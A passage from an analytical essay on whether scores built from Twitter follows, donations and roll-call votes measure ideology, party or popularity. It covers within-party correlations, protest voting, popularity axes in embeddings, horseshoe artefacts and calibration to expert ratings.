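| Expert ratings | 0.43 | 0.59 |

The first row is odd because the questionnaire comes closest here to a direct record of policy positions, yet the Twitter scores match it very well in one party and hardly at all in the other. Some of these figures probably rest on few people, since only some of the politicians with a Twitter score had also answered the questionnaire or served in a state legislature, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any single cell.

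Tausanovitch and Warshaw also checked whether each measure predicts votes in Congress better than party label does. For the 147 House members with Twitter scores, party label alone predicted 91.8% of votes correctly and the Twitter score predicted 92.4%. The Twitter score therefore reduced errors by 7.8%, or about six of the 82 errors that party label makes per thousand votes.

This gain is small, but so is the largest gain any score could make. DW-NOMINATE scores, which are calculated from the votes themselves, removed 15% of the errors over a longer run of Congresses, and the best possible ordering of members on one line removed 19.1%. The Twitter scores, which use no votes, removed about half the share that DW-NOMINATE did. In the Senate they removed 10.7%, against 15.4% for DW-NOMINATE, though only 64 senators had Twitter scores. So the follows carry some information about differences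 within parties, at least for sitting members.

The mismatches can be large for individuals. Peter King, a Republican congressman, had one of the most liberal voting records in his party, but both his Twitter score and survey respondents placed him in its more conservative half. Tausanovitch and Warshaw suggest that ideologically extreme users may prefer to follow politicians who are outspoken or who specialise in attacking the other side. This may apply to King, since it would make a combative moderate Republican look conservative. Donor scores also misplace some politicians. In several Congresses, they put Henry Waxman, whose votes were among the most liberal of any Democrat's, in the more conservative half of his party.

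The choice of measure can change the answer to a research question. Among Democratic candidates, being one standard deviation further right on the donor scale was associated with a vote share 4.8 points higher, after controlling for the district's presidential vote. On the Twitter scale, the same difference was associated with a vote share 3.4 points lower. The Twitter estimate covers only 50 candidates and could easily be due to chance, but a researcher who had only that measure would have no good evidence that moderation helps Democrats.

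### Different things, or one thing measured badly

Tausanovitch and Warshaw offer two explanations for the weak agreement. Each measure may capture an orientation specific to its own domain, because people have different incentives when they follow, donate and vote. Many donors give strategically to close races, for instance, while following an account is more like expressing a taste. Alternatively, all six measures may capture the same ideology with a lot of measurement error.

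The second explanation is more plausible than it may sound, because random error lowers the correlation within parties far more than the pooled correlation. Suppose two measures capture exactly the same beliefs, which have a standard deviation of 0.3 within each party, and each measure adds its own random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The within-party correlation is then 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, while the pooled correlation is still 0.92. We therefore can't tell from a within-party correlation of 0.5 alone which explanation is right.

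To separate them, you need to know how well each measure agrees with itself. For the Twitter scores, a researcher could split the users at random into two halves, estimate every politician's position from each half, and correlate the two sets of positions within each party. This number is the measure's reliability. Random error lowers the correlation between two measures according to a standard formula:

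observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

The observed correlation of 0.42 among Republicans would imply a true correlation of 0.47 if both reliabilities were 0.9, and 0.84 if both were 0.5. The measures would mostly capture different things in the first case, and the same thing with a lot of noise in the second. However, the split detects only random error. If Twitter users consistently overrate how conservative outspoken politicians are, both halves will contain the same bias.

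There is some evidence of that kind of consistent difference. When Tausanovitch and Warshaw plotted the party averages between 1980 and 2012, roll-call scores showed the parties moving steadily apart, with nearly all of the movement among Republicans. On the donor scores, the parties didn't begin to separate until the mid-1990s, and Democrats did most of the moving. The questionnaire, which covers 1996 to 2006, also showed nearly all of the movement among Democrats. Random error averages out over a whole party, so it can't produce trends that contradict each other like this. For those two measures, at least, the setting matters. The Twitter scores existed for only one Congress, so they couldn't be plotted over time.

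Bonica replied with a third explanation, that the measures reflect the same beliefs but weight the issues differently. An issue that comes up often in the data affects the axis more than one that comes up rarely. To illustrate this, he took the business and abortion ratings of legislators that he had used to measure constraint, and compared a score based only on the business rating with one that weighted business at a quarter and abortion at three quarters. The two scores correlated at 0.79 across Congress, but at 0.56 among Democrats and 0.48 among Republicans. The within-party correlations are close to the averages that Tausanovitch and Warshaw found, even though both scores describe the same legislators with the same opinions.

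In Bonica's explanation, beliefs still lie behind the scores, but there is no single correct ordering to recover. If Twitter users care more about immigration and Congress votes more often on spending, the two axes will differ without either being wrong. Someone who thinks the axis depends on its setting could accept all of this.

### Votes in Congress as a test of ideology

Most of these comparisons treat roll-call votes as the standard. If party competition shapes the votes too, agreement with them is weak evidence that a score measures ideology. In *Beyond Ideology* (2009), a study of the US Senate, the political scientist Frances Lee argues that many party fights are about power rather than the proper role of government. Senators from the two parties fight even over matters where liberals and conservatives broadly agree. A president's proposals divide the parties because the outcome affects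 the president's reputation, and floor votes on popular or trivial measures give senators a chance to embarrass their opponents.

In *Partisan Conflict Separate from the Policy*, an interview with Andy Fitch, Lee said the party out of power is free to criticise from every direction. It can oppose both spending cuts and budget deficits, or refuse to raise the debt ceiling. After Senate Democrats lost their majority in 1980, they began to stage votes on subjects like cuts to Social Security to put Republicans on the spot. Party unity can hide beliefs as well as exaggerate them. Lee noted that some Republicans still strongly supported free trade, but that roll calls barely showed it.

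NOMINATE and similar programs use only yea and nay votes, so they treat a staged vote the same as a sincere one. LegBranch's *Polarization is an output of our process* quotes Lee's conclusion that the methods scholars use to infer the policy distance between the parties can't distinguish partisan conflict from ideological conflict. Her point applies at least as strongly to follows, since rooting for a party and agreeing with its policies can lead people to follow the same accounts.

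### How fifteen issues can look like one axis

Even if every legislator voted sincerely, a single strong axis would not show that their opinions lie on a single line. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014) demonstrated this in *Polarization and Ideology* with simulated legislatures in which they set the number of issues themselves.

Each simulated legislature had 101 members and between one and twenty issues, and each member had a separate position on every issue. Within a party, a member's position on one issue was independent of their position on any other. The two parties' average positions differed on one to four of the issues. Members were more likely to vote for the option closer to their own views, and no party leaders pressured them. Aldrich and colleagues ran 3,600 of these simulations, gave 525 votes from each to a version of NOMINATE, and checked how well one axis explained the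 votes. As a benchmark, they used the range of results for the real Senate from 1945 to 2010.

When the parties did not differ, one axis did as well as it does in the real Senate only if the true number of issues was between one and three. A gap of only about three standard deviations between the parties made one axis enough, whether there were one, seven or fifteen issues. That is similar to the gap in the Senate of 1959 to 1961, perhaps the least polarised since the Second World War. The effect was weaker when the parties differed on just one issue.

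An example shows why. Suppose there are fifteen unrelated issues, each with a variance of 1 inside the parties, and the parties are four units apart on four of them. The variance along the line that joins the two party averages is 1 + 4 × 2² = 17, and in each of the other fourteen directions it is still 1. That line therefore accounts for 17/31, or 55%, of all the variation in opinion, and each other direction accounts for about 3%. A program that looks for the main axis will return the line between the parties, and the remaining directions will look like noise.

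Scaling each party separately removes the gap, and in the simulations this approximately recovered the true number of issues. Aldrich and colleagues then did the same with real Senate votes. When all senators are scaled together, a single axis has explained a growing share of the votes since the 1960s. Within each party there was no such trend, and if anything the number of axes rose slightly. This looks more like parties moving apart in a many-sided politics than like politics being reduced to a single axis. They acknowledge that this is not a formal test, because choosing how many axes are enough is a judgement call. Scaling one party at a time also drops the votes on which that party was united.

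The history of the American axis is the best argument for including "setting" in the name of this reading. Civil rights and abortion once lay outside the main axis and moved onto it after the parties took opposing sides. The single axis largely disappears in the Confederate Congress, which lacked strong parties, and in some state legislatures without strong two-party competition. If the axis consists of whatever divides the parties at the time, a score of +1 summarises different sets of opinions in 1960 and 2010.

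The gap between Democratic and Republican users could easily dominate the first axis of an embedding of follows. This will happen if the list of accounts consists mainly of politicians from the two parties and most users follow mainly one side. The first axis would then hardly show disagreements within each group, even if users disagreed about fifteen separate things. One way to check for them is to fit the embedding again on the followers of one party only.

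Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show whether many issues really do reduce to one ideology or party loyalty only makes it look that way. They also concede that legislators hold quite consistent positions over time even within their own parties, so party can't be the only influence on their votes.

### Same vote, opposite reasons

Roll calls have a further weakness at the extremes. If a survey asks whether people are happy with the current enforcement of immigration laws, those who want more deportations will say no, and so will those who want none. Most scaling methods assume that the chance of a given answer only rises or only falls along the axis, so they can't represent a question that both ends answer one way and the middle another.

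In *Ends Against the Middle*, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023) found that members of Congress at opposite ideological ends often vote together for different reasons. Early in 2019, for example, House Republicans opposed a bill to avoid a government shutdown because it had no money for a border wall, while some left-wing Democrats opposed it because it didn't cut funding for border detention enough. A standard method scores these Democrats as similar to Republicans because of such votes. This is why the Squad's voting record makes its members look like centrists, and why DW-NOMINATE put Ocasio-Cortez to the right of about 90% of House Democrats.

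Duck-Mayr and Montgomery used a model in which support for a bill can peak at some point on the axis and fall on both sides. Using 846 votes by 438 members in that Congress, the model placed the Squad at the liberal end of the House and most other members about where the standard method places them. Nearly 17% of the votes had the ends-against-the-middle shape, or something like it. Between 2007 and 2021, the share ranged from about one in ten to one in three, depending on the chamber and the Congress.

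This weakens the case for using roll calls as a standard, but it is not evidence that the main axis measures only party. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery regard their scores as a better measure of the same ideology. Follows have a similar problem. If users at both political extremes follow the same anti-establishment commentator, a one-axis model of follows will tend to place the commentator in the middle.

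### The case for ideology after the criticism

Recent work supports the view that errors in the roll-call scores explain some of the poor within-party agreement. Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, define a protest vote as a majority-party member's vote against a bill that the member prefers to the status quo, when at least 90% of the party votes for it. Their model uses House votes from 1889 to 2022 to jointly estimate each majority-party member's position and probability of protesting.

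The model can separate people whom a simpler model would confuse. Ocasio-Cortez and Barbara Lee, a California Democrat, both have very liberal records, but only Ocasio-Cortez has cast many protest votes. Jared Golden, a moderate Democrat, was the only member of his party to vote against a bill on background checks for gun buyers, and the model counts that vote as conservative because it fits the rest of his record. In the Congress of 2021 to 2023, a standard model ranked the six members of the Squad between 56th and 187th most liberal in the House. Accounting for protest votes made them six of the seven most liberal. According to the University of Chicago's *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds*, protest votes are only about 1% to 3% of the total.

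The adjusted scores also agree better with measures that don't use roll calls, such as donor scores, even in the years before the Squad arrived. So studies that tested other measures against ordinary roll-call scores probably made those measures look somewhat worse than they are, though Fowler and Lewis expect the effect on most research to be modest. The correction doesn't change the 0.57 and 0.42 averages, because they don't use votes in Congress. They compare the six measures, including Twitter scores, donor scores and expert ratings, with one another.

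Bonica's other result gives more support to the ideology side. He trained a program to predict members' DW-NOMINATE scores from who had given them money, rather than letting it find the main axis in donations. The predictions distinguished members of the same party much better than the earlier measures did. For new candidates, forecasts from money raised before they took office predicted later votes as accurately as scores from their first two years of actual votes. Donors evidently know a good deal about who is a moderate, and the main axis had captured only part of that information. The same may well be true of follows, in which case the problem is the habit of treating the first axis as ideology. But a program trained on roll-call scores learns to reproduce those scores, including any effects of party competition on them.

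A more basic reply is that people often join a party because of what they believe, so a score that records party also records a lot about their beliefs. This is why the axis is useful for guessing the average opinions of large groups. But it doesn't justify using the score to call one Democrat more left-wing than another. That requires evidence that the score tracks ideology within a party, and for politicians on Twitter this evidence is positive but weak.

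### From politicians to ordinary users

Congress is an unusual test case because its parties barely overlap. Ordinary Democrats and Republicans overlap much more, so they are closer to the bottom rows of the first table, where a pooled correlation is more informative. How much more informative depends heavily on the spread within each party. Eady and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between news-sharing scores and survey measures for ordinary Twitter users. If this spread is 0.6 of the distance from a party's centre to the midpoint between the parties, party alone would produce a correlation of 0.74, so the result would be no evidence that the scores track beliefs beyond party. If the spread equals that distance, the same 0.73 implies a within-party correlation of 0.46.

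A direct test would link survey answers to accounts, score people on specific policy questions, and compare only people who identify with the same party. If Democrats with more left-wing scores also tend to want higher taxes and looser immigration rules than other Democrats, the score reflects ideology in the strict sense. If Democrats' scores are unrelated to their policy answers, the score is only a party label. Tausanovitch and Warshaw suggest that such measures can still be used to guess people's party where no better record exists.

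## The view that the axis measures popularity and network position

Follows reflect much besides left and right. A handful of accounts have millions of followers and most have hardly any, and people tend to follow accounts that post in their own language, cover their own region or belong to their own circle. An embedding reproduces these patterns along with any political ones, so the third view holds that popularity and network position explain much of what an axis shows. The case is strong for raw follow data, where popularity usually forms the largest axis. It is narrower once an analyst corrects for popularity, but the usual corrections still misplace famous politicians.

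### One account that everyone follows

Take the six-user table again, in the version where all six users also follow a fifth account, P, which now stands for a star. A plain singular value decomposition, which does not remove anyone's totals first, splits this table into two patterns:

| Pattern | Size | Users 1–3 | Users 4–6 | L1, L2 | R1, R2 | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | √12 ≈ 3.46 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
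| Second | √6 ≈ 2.45 | 1 | −1 | ½ | −½ | 0 |

The first axis measures popularity. Every user has the same position on it, and P has twice the weight of any other account because it has twice as many followers. The second axis separates left from right. Without P the two patterns were tied, so one star account is enough to put popularity first. With ten such stars, the popularity pattern makes up 92% of the table and the left-right pattern 8%.

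An analyst who labelled the first axis "ideology" here would be ranking accounts by popularity. Few researchers make that mistake with a short list of politicians, because correspondence analysis removes popularity first. But as the worked example of that method showed, it also puts P at exactly 0, whatever its politics. P could be a centrist president or a far-right senator whom three left-wing users follow to keep an eye on, and the 1s in the table would be the same.

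So popularity can lead researchers to mistake fame for the main political axis and, separately, to mistake a famous partisan for a moderate. Correcting the axis does not fix the second error.

### Popularity in recommender models and network embeddings

The popularity axis also appears in larger tables. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, trained three recommender models on data from the film site MovieLens, the Chinese review site Douban and the Brazilian news site Globo. They applied singular value decomposition to each model's predicted scores and compared the leading item pattern with the number of interactions each item had. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional, was above 0.98 in every case.

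The cosine of 0.98 should be compared with a baseline, because two lists of positive numbers can have a fairly high cosine even if they are unrelated. In the table with P, the follower counts are 3, 3, 3, 3 and 6. Their cosine with a flat list of five 1s is 0.95, although that list contains no information about popularity. Real data are far more skewed. On Douban, the most popular 20% of items account for 86.3% of interactions, so a flat list could reach a cosine of at most about 0.52, which makes 0.98 a strong result.

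Lin and colleagues also prove that skew alone guarantees some of this. Suppose the popularity of the *g*-th most popular item is proportional to 1/*g*^α, so that a larger α means a steeper drop from the stars to the rest. For α above 2 and a model with enough capacity:

cosine ≥ √[(2 − ζ(α)) / ζ(2α)], where ζ(α) = 1 + 1/2^α + 1/3^α + …

The minimum is 0.89 when α is 3 and 0.96 when α is 4. The proof does not depend on what the items are, so it would apply to politicians as well as to any other kind of item.

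Popularity becomes more dominant when a model keeps fewer axes. As Lin and colleagues reduced the number of axes, the leading one took a larger share of the total and the recommendations shifted towards popular items. In one model trained on Douban, the most popular 20% of items filled over 99.7% of the recommendation slots. Ideology studies usually keep only one or two axes, so they depend heavily on removing popularity beforehand.

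Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* how training produces the effect in models that learn by ranking items a user chose above items the user did not choose. Each choice pulls the item's position towards that user's position. A niche item's small, distinctive audience pulls it in a particular direction. A popular item's large, mixed audience has an average position close to the average of all users, so popular items all move in the same direction, and those with more users are pulled harder. The same arithmetic would apply to a senator with followers on both sides.

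Researchers measured a "popularity direction" by subtracting the average position of the least popular items from that of the most popular ones. In a model trained on MovieLens ratings, an item's position along this direction had a 0.99 correlation with its popularity. Some correlation was inevitable because they used popularity to choose the direction, but the relationship did not have to be almost perfectly linear. *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates* (2025) shows that popularity need not line up with the first axis alone, and that it always fits the first few axes together at least as closely. Removing only the first axis may therefore leave some of the popularity effect behind.

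Newer recommenders, which read a user's history as a sequence, contain the same information. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) reports that a linear classifier could use a model's internal representations to distinguish histories of popular items from histories of obscure ones with nearly 100% accuracy. The histories came from artificial users at the two extremes of popularity preference, which makes the task easier than it would be with real users.

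Embeddings of links between people or things behave similarly, though not always in the same direction. Many of these methods take a random walk along the links and treat the sequence of accounts visited as a sentence, so that accounts in the same sentences get similar positions. Kojaku, Yoon and colleagues (2021) point out in *Residual2Vec* that such a walk visits each account in proportion to its number of links (its degree). Your friends have more friends than you do on average for the same reason, since people with many friends appear on more people's lists of friends.

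An embedding can also reflect degree in a network that has no ideology. *Event Embedding of Protein Networks* (Sulc, 2026) embedded 16,201 human proteins from a database of their interactions. With DeepWalk, a standard random-walk method, a protein's distance from the origin correlated at −0.80 with its degree, and eight well-known hub proteins were 2.7 times closer to the centre of the map than random proteins. *Fast Geometric Embedding for Node Influence Maximization* (2025) used another method and found the opposite pattern in a network of Facebook friends. Popular people were farther from the origin, with a rank correlation of +0.86 between degree and distance. *Norm Augmented Graph AutoEncoders for Link Prediction* (2025) also found that better-connected accounts had longer position vectors. It explains that under the dot-product rule, a model can raise the predicted chance of many links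 at once by lengthening a vector.

Distance from the centre can mislead as a measure of extremism, because fame makes an account look moderate under one method and extreme under another.

An embedding that predicts missing follows well on the standard test may reflect little more than how popular each account is. In that test, a method must distinguish hidden real links from random unlinked pairs. Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, show that the usual way of sampling the links favours accounts with many connections (high degree), so a predictor that uses only degree can come close to the best possible score. They propose a version of the test that corrects for degree, and its results agree better with how well methods perform at recommendation.

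### Three corrections for popularity

Adding intercepts, removing totals and comparing with random networks are all ways to stop the axis from measuring popularity. To see how they affect a famous partisan, suppose a platform has 1,000 left-wing users at −1 and 1,000 right-wing users at +1, all equally active. A little-known left-wing backbencher has 95 followers on the left and 5 on the right. A famous partisan, further left than the backbencher, has 300 on the left and 200 on the right, because many opponents follow to see what the partisan will say next.

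| Correction | Backbencher | Firebrand |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepts (position in Barberá's model, γ = 1) | −0.76 | −0.13 |
| Removing totals (average position of followers) | −0.90 | −0.20 |
| Random networks (left-wing follows, relative to chance) | 1.9 times | 1.2 times |

In Barberá's model, an account's popularity term is the same for every user, so it cancels when we subtract right-wing users' log-odds of following the account from left-wing users' log-odds. The difference equals −4 times the account's position when γ is 1 and users are at −1 and +1. It is 3.04 for the backbencher and 0.54 for the firebrand. Correspondence analysis places each account at the average position of its followers, apart from a rescaling that is the same for all accounts.

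Kojaku and colleagues compare the real network with random ones, made by shuffling the links so that each account keeps its degree on average. They calculate how often a random walker would go from one account to another in the shuffled network, and fit the embedding only to the difference between the real network and the shuffled one. In the example, chance would give the backbencher 50 left-wing followers and the firebrand 250, so the ratios of actual to expected followers are 95/50 and 300/250.

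All three corrections stop the firebrand from dominating the map and put the firebrand much nearer the centre than the backbencher. The corrected positions measure how lopsided each politician's audience is, which is a good guide to their politics if people follow only politicians they agree with, but a poor one for politicians whose opponents also follow them.

The error can carry over from politicians' scores to those of ordinary users. When researchers score a new user by averaging the scores of the accounts the user follows, a committed left-winger who follows only famous left-wing politicians gets a score near the middle, as a real moderate does.

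### Popularity can survive the removal of totals

Removing totals takes out each account's average popularity, but not differences between kinds of user, such as between those who follow famous politicians and those who follow the whole party. In a second small table, each party has one leader and two backbenchers. Partisans follow all three politicians on their own side, and casual users follow only the two leaders.

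| | Left backbenchers (2) | Left leader | Right leader | Right backbenchers (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left partisans | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Casual users | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right partisans | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Correspondence analysis returns two axes. One runs from left to right. The other has the leaders and casual users at one end, and the backbenchers and partisans at the other, so it is an axis of fame even though the method has already removed follower totals. The result depends on how many casual users there are, assuming equal numbers of left and right partisans:

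| Casual users per left partisan | Leaders' distance from centre (backbenchers = 1) | Strength of left-right axis | Strength of fame axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The strength of an axis here is its squared singular value, which cannot exceed 1 in correspondence analysis. As the number of casual users grows, the leaders move towards the centre and the two axes become almost equally strong. A little noise in the data can then rotate the axes so that each becomes a blend of the two.

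German data show a similar pattern. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025) applied correspondence analysis to the Twitter followers of 433 members of the German parliament, collected in July 2023. The second axis had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the members' follower counts. The ordinary correlation, which is more sensitive to the few very large accounts, was 0.58. Party chairs and other well-known members were close together regardless of party. An analyst who expected a second political axis, such as attitudes to immigration, might easily have read one into this pattern.

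In Germany, fame was the second axis, so this is weaker evidence against the left-right axis than against the axes after it. Fame affects the left-right axis mainly by shifting the positions of the leaders, who matter more to political researchers than most members do.

### Audiences change over time

If an account's score is the average of its followers' scores, it will change when the mix of followers changes. Suppose 90% of a Democratic politician's followers are at −1 and 10% are at +1, for an average of −0.8. If the politician becomes a national figure and the share at +1 rises to 30%, the score becomes −0.4, even though the politician's opinions have not changed.

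Shen and colleagues found a shift of about this size for Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton between 2015 and 2022. They also tracked 1,176 Americans from an earlier experiment, along with 933 political accounts, from 2017 to 2022. They attribute the drift to people of all politics following prominent accounts to monitor what they post, which can make a well-known politician at one end of the spectrum look like a moderate.

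Their remedy is to add text. The method takes five steps:

1. For each pair of users, count the political accounts that both follow.
2. For the same pair, count the words that both have used at least once in their tweets.
3. Scale down both counts for users who follow or write a great deal.
4. Add the two, with equal weight.
5. Discard the first axis of the combined table, which mostly reflects activity and popularity, and use the second as the ideology score.

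Step 5 is the six-user table with its star account over again: popularity comes first, and left against right second.

The text helps because firebrands with mixed audiences still use the language of other firebrands. When Shen and colleagues compared the most extreme tenth of accounts with the more moderate half, the extreme accounts used words like "FBI", "Fox", "podcast" and "Hunter" more often, while the moderate ones preferred "veterans", "infrastructure" and "bipartisan". Follows still matter, because scores from text alone were worse at identifying moderates.

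Talking about the FBI reflects political style at least as much as policy position, so a combative politician with ordinary views could be placed further towards an extreme of the axis. The word lists can't be used to test this, because accounts are classed as extreme partly by the words they use. Most of the validation relies on party membership and media bias ratings, which a purely partisan measure would also match. The validation lacks a comparison with votes or policy positions within each party.

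A simulation in the same study used 100 artificial users whose true positions were known. Combining several sources recovered the users' order much better than a single source did, especially among the 25 users at one end. Because the simulation generated all the sources from the same underlying trait, this result shows that extra data reduce noise if words and follows measure the same thing, but it doesn't test whether they do.

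The participants' own scores were stable within 2017. By 2022, the average Republican score had fallen from 1.36 to 1.12, while the average Democratic score stayed at −0.92. Shen and colleagues suggest that some Republicans had become more moderate or more varied. These Republicans might instead have started following a wider range of accounts without changing their minds, and the politicians' scores are ambiguous in the same way.

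### Which users the sample leaves out

Of those 1,176 people, 704 remained in the final analysis. By 2022, 335 had closed or restricted their accounts, and 137 followed too few political accounts for a reliable score. The people who dropped out had been less active on Twitter. They were split about evenly between the parties, but 62% of those who remained were Democrats. Any finding about how users changed therefore applies only to active users who stayed.

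Most studies deliberately impose a rule of this kind, because people who follow a single politician add little information and can distort the axes. If a comedian runs for office and the comedian's fans follow no other politician, they and the comedian form a block with no links to the rest of the table. Correspondence analysis gives such a block an axis of strength 1, the maximum, so the leading axis may separate the comedian's fans from everybody else. Gaughan's British scores had a milder version of this problem, in which including people who followed only one MP ruined the ordering of the Conservatives.

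Barberá's rule that users must follow at least three political accounts also changes the results. In the table of leaders and backbenchers, casual users follow only two, so the rule would delete them all. If there were nine casual users per left partisan, deleting them would move the leaders from 0.1 to 1, level with their backbenchers, and the fame axis would vanish. This helps a researcher place the leaders correctly, but it badly distorts any estimate of how divided the public is, because the rule removes everyone who follows both sides and the remaining users look perfectly polarised.

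A sensible precaution is to repeat the analysis with several thresholds. If the order of the politicians changes little but the gap between the groups of users grows from one threshold to the next, the gap depends partly on the choice of threshold.

### Language, region and date

Popularity is only one kind of network position. *Two Fault Lines*, the study of Community Notes, warns that when researchers infer politics from who engages with the same material, network position reflects social circles as much as beliefs. Suppose a country's users are split evenly between two languages, and each language group is split evenly between left and right. In correspondence analysis, the singular value for two equal groups is the share of follows that stay inside a group minus the share that cross to the other. Language will therefore outrank politics if follows stay within a language group more often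 than within a political side.

If 95% of follows stay within the user's language and 80% stay within the user's political side, the singular values are 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for language and 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 for politics, so the first axis is language. Politics would come first only if users followed across political sides less often than across languages. Region works the same way, which is probably why Gaughan had to leave the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish nationalists out of the fitting.

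An embedding axis can also reflect date. Kojaku and colleagues embedded 242,789 nodes, each a scholarly journal in a particular year, linked by citations. Older methods produced a prominent ordering by date, since papers mostly cite recent work. The team compared the real citations with random networks that preserved each node's degree and the number of citations between every pair of years. This removed much of the date pattern, and the new positions were among the best at predicting a journal's subject and impact factor.

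The same approach would work for language, region or party if the analyst has a label for each account. For example, using random networks that preserve the number of follows within and between parties would remove the party gap, and the leading axis would then be whatever divides users within each party. But the method can only remove a pattern that somebody has thought to label.

### A curve produced by a single gradient

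A second axis can also appear when people differ in only one respect. The follows in the table of leaders, backbenchers and casual users could instead come from a group where the two "leaders" are little-known moderates and the "casual users" are committed centrists who follow the moderates on both sides, so that everyone differs only in left-right position. Because the follows are the same, correspondence analysis returns the same two axes, but the one that seemed to measure fame now separates the middle of the left-right line from both ends.

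The follows can't tell us which story is true. In Germany, knowing which members were party chairs makes fame the better explanation.

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explain where the extra axis comes from. These methods measure distances accurately only between people who are fairly close. A far-left user may share almost no follows with a centrist and none with a far-right user, so the two look about equally far from that user. The map can reproduce this only by bending the left-right line, so a plot of the first two axes shows an arch or horseshoe. They prove that evenly spaced people on a single line produce such a curve.

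They also applied a related method to 669 votes by 401 members of the US House in 2005, with distance based on how often two members disagreed. The result was two horseshoes, one per party. The first axis was about 17 times as strong as the second, and it separated Republicans from Democrats. To explain the shape, they built a model in which the members of each party are evenly spaced on a line and every Democrat is equally far from every Republican. If *x* runs from 0 at one end of a party to 1 at the other, the score on the first axis is approximately

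±cos(1.3 × (*x* − ½))

with a plus for one party and a minus for the other. A member in the middle of the party scores 1, and members at either end both score 0.80. So the first axis gives the most moderate and the most extreme Republican the same score, and the order within each party appears only on the second and third axes. Real votes are less tidy, because some members do cross party lines. The model nonetheless offers another reason why a score that separates the parties almost perfectly may be poor at ranking their members.

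Even the order within a party can mislead. Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, both Republicans, each took the liberal side on 3 of 20 votes chosen by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group, but never on the same vote. The method ranked them 248th and 373rd of the 401 members because it measures how often two people vote together, not how liberal they are.

The curve makes second axes hard to interpret in countries with many parties. *Your most telling friends* (2021) analysed the followers of French members of parliament and compared the axes with the Chapel Hill expert ratings. It interprets the first axis as left to right and the second as attitudes to European integration, and notes that other research has linked the second axis to being for or against the establishment. Both interpretations are plausible, but in France the parties most hostile to the European Union and most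 likely to attack the establishment are on the far left and far right. A bent left-right line would therefore match the experts' ratings on both subjects even if follows contained no information about Europe.

Ecologists found the same curve when they sorted species along a slope or a shoreline. They often "detrend" the second axis by removing whatever part of it the first axis predicts. This removes the artefact, but it would also remove a real divide between the centre and the extremes. A better check for France is whether, among parties at a similar point on the left-right scale, the second axis still tracks views on Europe.

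## The view that an axis has no meaning until it is matched to an outside measure

The second axis among French users could reflect attitudes to Europe, hostility to the establishment, or a left-right line that the method has bent into a curve. Pedro Ramaciotti (who has also published as Ramaciotti Morales), Jean-Philippe Cointet and colleagues consider this kind of uncertainty normal. They hold that an embedding produces several unnamed axes, and that an axis gains meaning only when someone matches it to a scale that already has one. They presented their method in *Inferring Attitudinal Spaces in Social Networks* (2022). In their software documentation, *Language-Independent Network Attitudinal Embedding*, they write that the dimensions of the initial embedding "don't have explicit meaning".

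Like the other camps, they accept that follows do not determine an axis's direction, zero point or units. These therefore have to come from somewhere else, and calibration, which means matching the embedding to an outside scale, supplies all three.

Researchers can't rely on the order of the axes either. In *Measuring the accuracy of social network ideological embeddings using language models*, Ramaciotti Morales and Muñoz Zolotoochin (2021) embedded the followers of 187 members of parliament (MPs) in Chile and 515 in France. They compared the average position of each party's MPs with an outside left-right score, taken from coded party manifestos in Chile and from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey in France. In Chile the first axis matched left-right, with a correlation of 0.91. In France the second axis did, at 0.94, while the first was related to attitudes towards the European Union. In *Your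 most telling friends*, also about followers of French MPs, the first axis was the left-right one and the second was related to attitudes towards the European Union. A researcher who always labelled the first axis "ideology" would therefore have measured left-right position in one French dataset and views on Europe in the other.

The French comparison also shows what calibration adds. On the survey's scale, 0 is far left, 5 is the centre and 10 is far right, and the fitted line was

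left-right score = 5.6 + 3.3 × position on the second axis

A user at 0 on the axis therefore scores 5.6, slightly right of centre, and a user at −1 scores 2.3.

### From party averages to a scale

A large application of the method comes from Vendeville, Royo-Letelier and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the political landscape from data traces*. In February 2023 they collected the followers of 883 French MPs and kept those who followed at least three, which left 978,206 users and 9.6 million follows. They chose follows over retweets because big events, such as the invasion of Ukraine or the fight over French pensions, can temporarily change who retweets whom. The method has five steps:

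1. Run correspondence analysis on the table of follows and keep several axes instead of one.
2. Average the positions of each party's MPs.
3. Look up each party's scores in the Chapel Hill survey, which covers left-right, immigration, the European Union and many other subjects.
4. For each scale, find the constant and the weights on the axes that best turn the party averages into the expert scores.
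5. Apply the same constant and weights to every user and MP.

Here is a small invented example with three parties and two axes:

| Party | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Experts' left-right score | Experts' anti-elite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The left-right score is 5 + 3 × axis 1, and the anti-elite score is 8 − 6 × axis 2. A user at (0.5, 0.5) gets a left-right score of 6.5 and an anti-elite score of 5. A user at (0, −0.5) gets an anti-elite score of 11, which is outside the scale because the map extends beyond the parties used to fit it.

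Each party supplies one equation, and a map from *D* axes has *D* + 1 unknowns (*D* weights and a constant), so *P* parties can support at most *P* − 1 axes. Vendeville and colleagues could match 11 parties to the 2023 survey and 9 to the 2019 survey, so they used the first 10 axes for 2023 and the first 8 for 2019.

At that limit the map can reproduce any scores. If the names of parties A, B and C have 4, 11 and 7 letters, the formula 5.5 + 1.5 × axis 1 + 5.5 × axis 2 recovers all three numbers exactly, and gives the user at (0.5, 0.5) a score of nine letters. A perfect fit to the parties is therefore no evidence that the axes are related to the scale.

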